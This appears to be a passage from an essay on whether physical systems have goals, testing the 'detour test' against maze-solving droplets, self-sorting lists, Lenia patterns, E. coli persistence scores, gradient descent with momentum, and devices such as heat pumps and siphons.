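*Physical maze solvers* compares this to C. Y. Lee's 1961 algorithm. A computer labels the squares next to the exit 1, their neighbors 2, and so on through the maze. From any square, repeatedly moving to a neighbor with a lower label then leads out by a shortest path. In the droplet's maze, the spreading acid replaces the labels, and the droplet only has to follow it.

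James's filings get stuck because the card lets magnetism through but not iron. If the maze's walls let acid through but not droplets, a droplet could get stuck against a wall too. So the detour in this experiment comes from the field, not the droplet.

In *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets*, Mukhopadhyay, Niu and colleagues (2026) removed the source at the exit. Their droplets, about 4 millimeters wide, release a polymer and move away from where it is most concentrated. At a junction, the polymer builds up in the dead end but spreads out along the open channel, so the droplet tends to turn towards the open channel. In a maze with 17 junctions, 60 droplets took an average of 321 seconds to get out. They chose the correct branch on the first attempt about 80 percent of the time.

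Here the droplet creates the field that steers it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues model its motion as

m r″ + γ r′ = β∇c + noise

where r is the droplet's position, m its mass, γ the friction, c the polymer concentration and β a negative number. This is also the equation for a ball with inertia, friction and noise on a surface whose height is proportional to c. The difference is that the surface rises under the ball wherever it lingers, which pushes it out of places where an ordinary ball would stay.

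The detour therefore comes partly from the droplet, but the exit does not attract it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that the method works only if the target is at an open end or in a larger reservoir. If they had put the target at the end of a closed channel, the droplet would have tended to avoid it. The droplet gets out of the maze because the experimenters chose a maze where avoiding dead ends leads to the exit.

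### Lists that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) argue in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* that even simple sorting programs can get around obstacles, which James's magnets can't do. In their version of bubble sort, each number in a list follows its own rule, swapping with its left neighbor if that neighbor is larger or with its right neighbor if that neighbor is smaller. To create obstacles, they "froze" some numbers, which stopped them from starting swaps. In some runs, other numbers couldn't move the frozen ones either.

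They measured progress by "sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one before. (The first number always counts.) When sortedness fell and then rose, they calculated a score for delayed gratification:

(rise − fall) / fall

Over 100 runs each, the average score for bubble sort was 0.24 with no frozen numbers, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. The score for insertion sort rose from 1.1 to 1.19, and a third method showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first two methods backtrack more when they meet obstacles, so the backtracking isn't random.

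The score doesn't measure how much a program backtracks, however. A fall of 2 points followed by a rise of 3 scores 0.5, while a fall of 20 followed by a rise of 25 scores only 0.25. It is also doubtful that bubble sort backtracks at all. Here is one way it can sort a list of four numbers with none of them frozen:

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
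| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

The apparent detour comes from measuring progress by sortedness, which falls after the first swap. The number of pairs in the wrong order falls with every swap, because swapping two neighbors corrects their order and leaves every other pair in the same order. Freezing a number can prevent a swap but can't make a swap increase this count, so the count is a Lyapunov function for both bubble sort and insertion sort.

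An immovable number stops bubble sort much as the card stops the filings. In the list 3 2 1, if the 2 can't move, the 3 and the 1 can never change places, because each would have to swap with the 2 first. In a longer list, the numbers on each side of an immovable one get sorted but can't cross it, which leaves at most two breaks in the order for each immovable number. Zhang and colleagues found averages of 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37 breaks with one, two and three immovable numbers, close to the maximums of 2, 4 and 6.

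### Turning away without a destination

Some patterns in the simulated world of Lenia change course near obstacles. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* tested four kinds of pattern in ten environments with blanked-out regions, which can distort or destroy a pattern that comes too close. It started each pattern in 360 different directions and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. Three kinds tended to turn away from the blank regions or travel along their edges, while the fourth usually died.

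To find the cause, the researchers blanked out a small block of cells at each point on each pattern's body. The pattern turned away from the side where cells were blanked. The largest turns came from blanking cells near spots where doing so was fatal, and only after a long recovery in which the pattern became badly distorted. A pattern that recovers returns to its old shape but not necessarily its old heading, because Lenia's rules don't favor any direction.

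The pattern's own dynamics produce these turns, and no outside field leads it around the obstacle. But the pattern isn't trying to reach anything on the other side. After escaping the jar, the frog goes up to the air, while a Lenia pattern continues in its new direction. The pattern could be said to have the goal of keeping its shape, but then the blank region pushes it away from its goal and it recovers, as a marble does after a push. The researchers also note that turning away from blank regions, rather than towards them, is a fixed property of each pattern that could have been different.

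### Scoring persistence

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose a way to measure how persistently something moves towards a goal. If G of its N moves bring it closer, and R is the fraction of random moves that would do so, then its persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Random movement has a persistence of 0 on average, and moving closer to the target every time has a persistence of 1. Persistence was measured for *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical increased towards one end, with each bacterium's position recorded every half second. In most of the channel, it was about 0.04. Since random movement would be in the right direction half the time (R = 0.5), about 52 percent of the bacteria's moves were in the right direction.

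*E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and turning at random, and its straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. The field provides the direction, but the bacterium has to detect the change in concentration and adjust its runs. A marble creeping through honey does neither, yet every move takes it closer to the bottom of the bowl. With the same R, it scores 1, which is 25 times the bacterium's score. This comparison supports Lee and McShea's warning that their scores can't show which systems have goals.

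The bacteria faced no obstacle, so the experiment did not test for detours. Under the formula, a detour would lower a system's persistence. Suppose Romeo takes 10 steps away from Juliet to reach a gate, then 30 steps towards her. If R is 0.5, his persistence is 0.5, half that of the marble.

Lee and McShea's other measure, plasticity, depends on how much path length increases with starting distance. If Romeo always has to walk twice the straight-line distance, he scores 0.5 on plasticity too, compared with 1 for a direct path. They suggest adjusting R for walls and other limits on movement, but leave a similar correction for plasticity to later work. Measuring distance along the open path would raise both of Romeo's scores to 1, but the scores would no longer show that he made a detour.

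### Gradient descent at a barrier

Plain gradient descent can get stuck in a shallow hollow, much like the bubbles under the jar. Momentum can carry a run over a hump, but it can also carry it to a worse place. Consider the surface

L(x) = (x² − 1)² − 0.3x

which is the mirror image of the uneven surface used earlier. Its deeper hollow is at about x = 1.04, and its shallower one is at about −0.96. Starting from x = 2 with a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent settles in the deeper hollow. If each step also includes 0.9 of the previous step, the run goes straight through the deeper hollow, crosses the hump on its eighth step and settles in the shallower one.

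On the original surface, which has +0.3x in place of −0.3x, the deeper hollow is on the left. The same settings again carry the run over the hump, but this time it ends in the deeper hollow. Someone who saw only this second run might think it had accepted a temporary rise in the loss to reach a lower loss later.

Random noise isn't affected by what lies ahead either, since the time a run takes to leave a hollow doesn't depend on how deep the next one is.

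A programmer could make the run more like the frog by adding noise only when the loss stops falling and saving the best parameters found so far. The run would then start exploring because it was stuck and keep a new position because it was better, though it would still start in a random direction.

To choose a detour because of where it leads, the program has to compare places before it moves. Suppose it calculates the loss at points one, two and three units away on each side whenever it gets stuck. In the shallower hollow of the original surface, at x = 0.96, it finds a lower loss two units to the left, so it crosses the hump, although the loss rises from 0.29 to 1.01 on the way. In the deeper hollow of the mirror-image surface, at x = 1.04, all six points have a higher loss, so it stays.

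With this addition, gradient descent passes the detour test in a stronger sense than the frog, because what lies beyond the hump determines whether it sets off and in which direction. Checking six points is enough on a line, but a large network has far too many directions for a program to check them all.

### Flies, heat pumps and siphons

An ordinary thermostat fails the detour test, since it never cools a room in order to warm it. Anyone who thinks thermostats have goals will say the test is too strict. Some animals fail it too. A fly may buzz against a closed window when the one beside it is open, and most people would still say it was trying to get out. It may be unable to find the open window. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that something, including gradient descent, has no goal. The same is true of the filings, so this is no reason to think that gradient descent has a goal.

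Some heating systems do make a detour. When ice forms on the outdoor part of a heat pump, many models briefly run in reverse, taking heat from the house to melt the ice. The house may cool slightly, but afterwards the pump can heat it better. Engineers expected the ice and programmed this response, so the detour is better evidence of their foresight than of the pump's. A fairer test would use an obstacle the designers hadn't planned for.

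Others will say that the test is too weak, because droplets seem to pass it. McShea might not see this as a problem. His introduction to field theory, *Teleology*, describes someone driving to the post office who takes a detour around a closed road. It suggests that wanting to get there is itself a large field in the brain that directs the driver's thoughts and actions. If so, we can't deny that the droplet has a goal just because a field steers it.

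Living cells can solve mazes in a similar way. *Physical maze solvers* describes epithelial cells, the kind that line the body's surfaces, which use up the growth factor around them. Dead ends have a limited supply, but more keeps coming in from the exit, so a cell that follows the growth factor crawls out. One could conclude either that the droplet has a goal because the cell does, or that getting out of a maze this way is poor evidence of a goal, even in a cell.

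A siphon is harder to accept as a goal-seeker. If a hose full of water runs from a tank over the side and down to a bucket, water climbs over the side and ends up lower than it started. The flow even depends on what lies beyond the obstacle, since it stops if someone raises the far end of the hose to the level of the water in the tank. But somebody had to provide the route, and if they pinch the hose, the water stays in the tank. To pass the test convincingly, a system should therefore get around several different obstacles without a ready-made channel.

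### A wall that lets the signal through

In a better experiment, following the field wouldn't lead the system around the obstacle. The barrier would stop the system but let the signal from the goal through, as the card does with magnetism. It would have one opening, on the left in half the trials and on the right in the other half, and the path to it would at first lead away from the goal. The system would also need a fair chance to find out where the opening is, for example by seeing it.

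The filings would press against the barrier, and Lagzi's droplets probably would too. The oil droplets in *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* (2016) might do better. A chemical gradient can guide them through a maze, but they also avoid their own chemical trails. If one got stuck at the barrier, its trail might push it away until it happened to find the opening, much as the frog does.

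A system's initial direction would show whether it chose the detour. A droplet pushed away by its own trail would start towards the opening in about half of the trials, whereas a person who could see the opening and wanted to reach the goal would do so almost every time. Chance would produce 18 or more correct starts in 20 trials only about once in 5,000 experiments.

Some trials should have no goal behind the barrier. Mukhopadhyay's droplets might head for the opening anyway, because they move towards open space. If a system heads for the opening only when there is a goal, and does so with unfamiliar barriers too, that is good evidence that it takes the detour because the detour leads to the goal.

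James's view predicts a clear difference between animals that choose a route and objects that a force pushes or pulls. If McShea is right that goal-directedness comes in degrees, giving droplets more sensors and more fields to follow might improve their results gradually, with no obvious point at which they acquired a goal. The experiment could count against either prediction, but it couldn't refute the view that a thermostat has a goal, because on that view having a goal doesn't require the ability to get around obstacles.

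Standard optimizers would fail a version of this experiment on a loss surface, because their first move can't depend on where a distant opening is. The program that checks six distant points could start in the right direction each time. Anyone who treats a chosen detour as proof of a goal would therefore have to say that this program has a goal.
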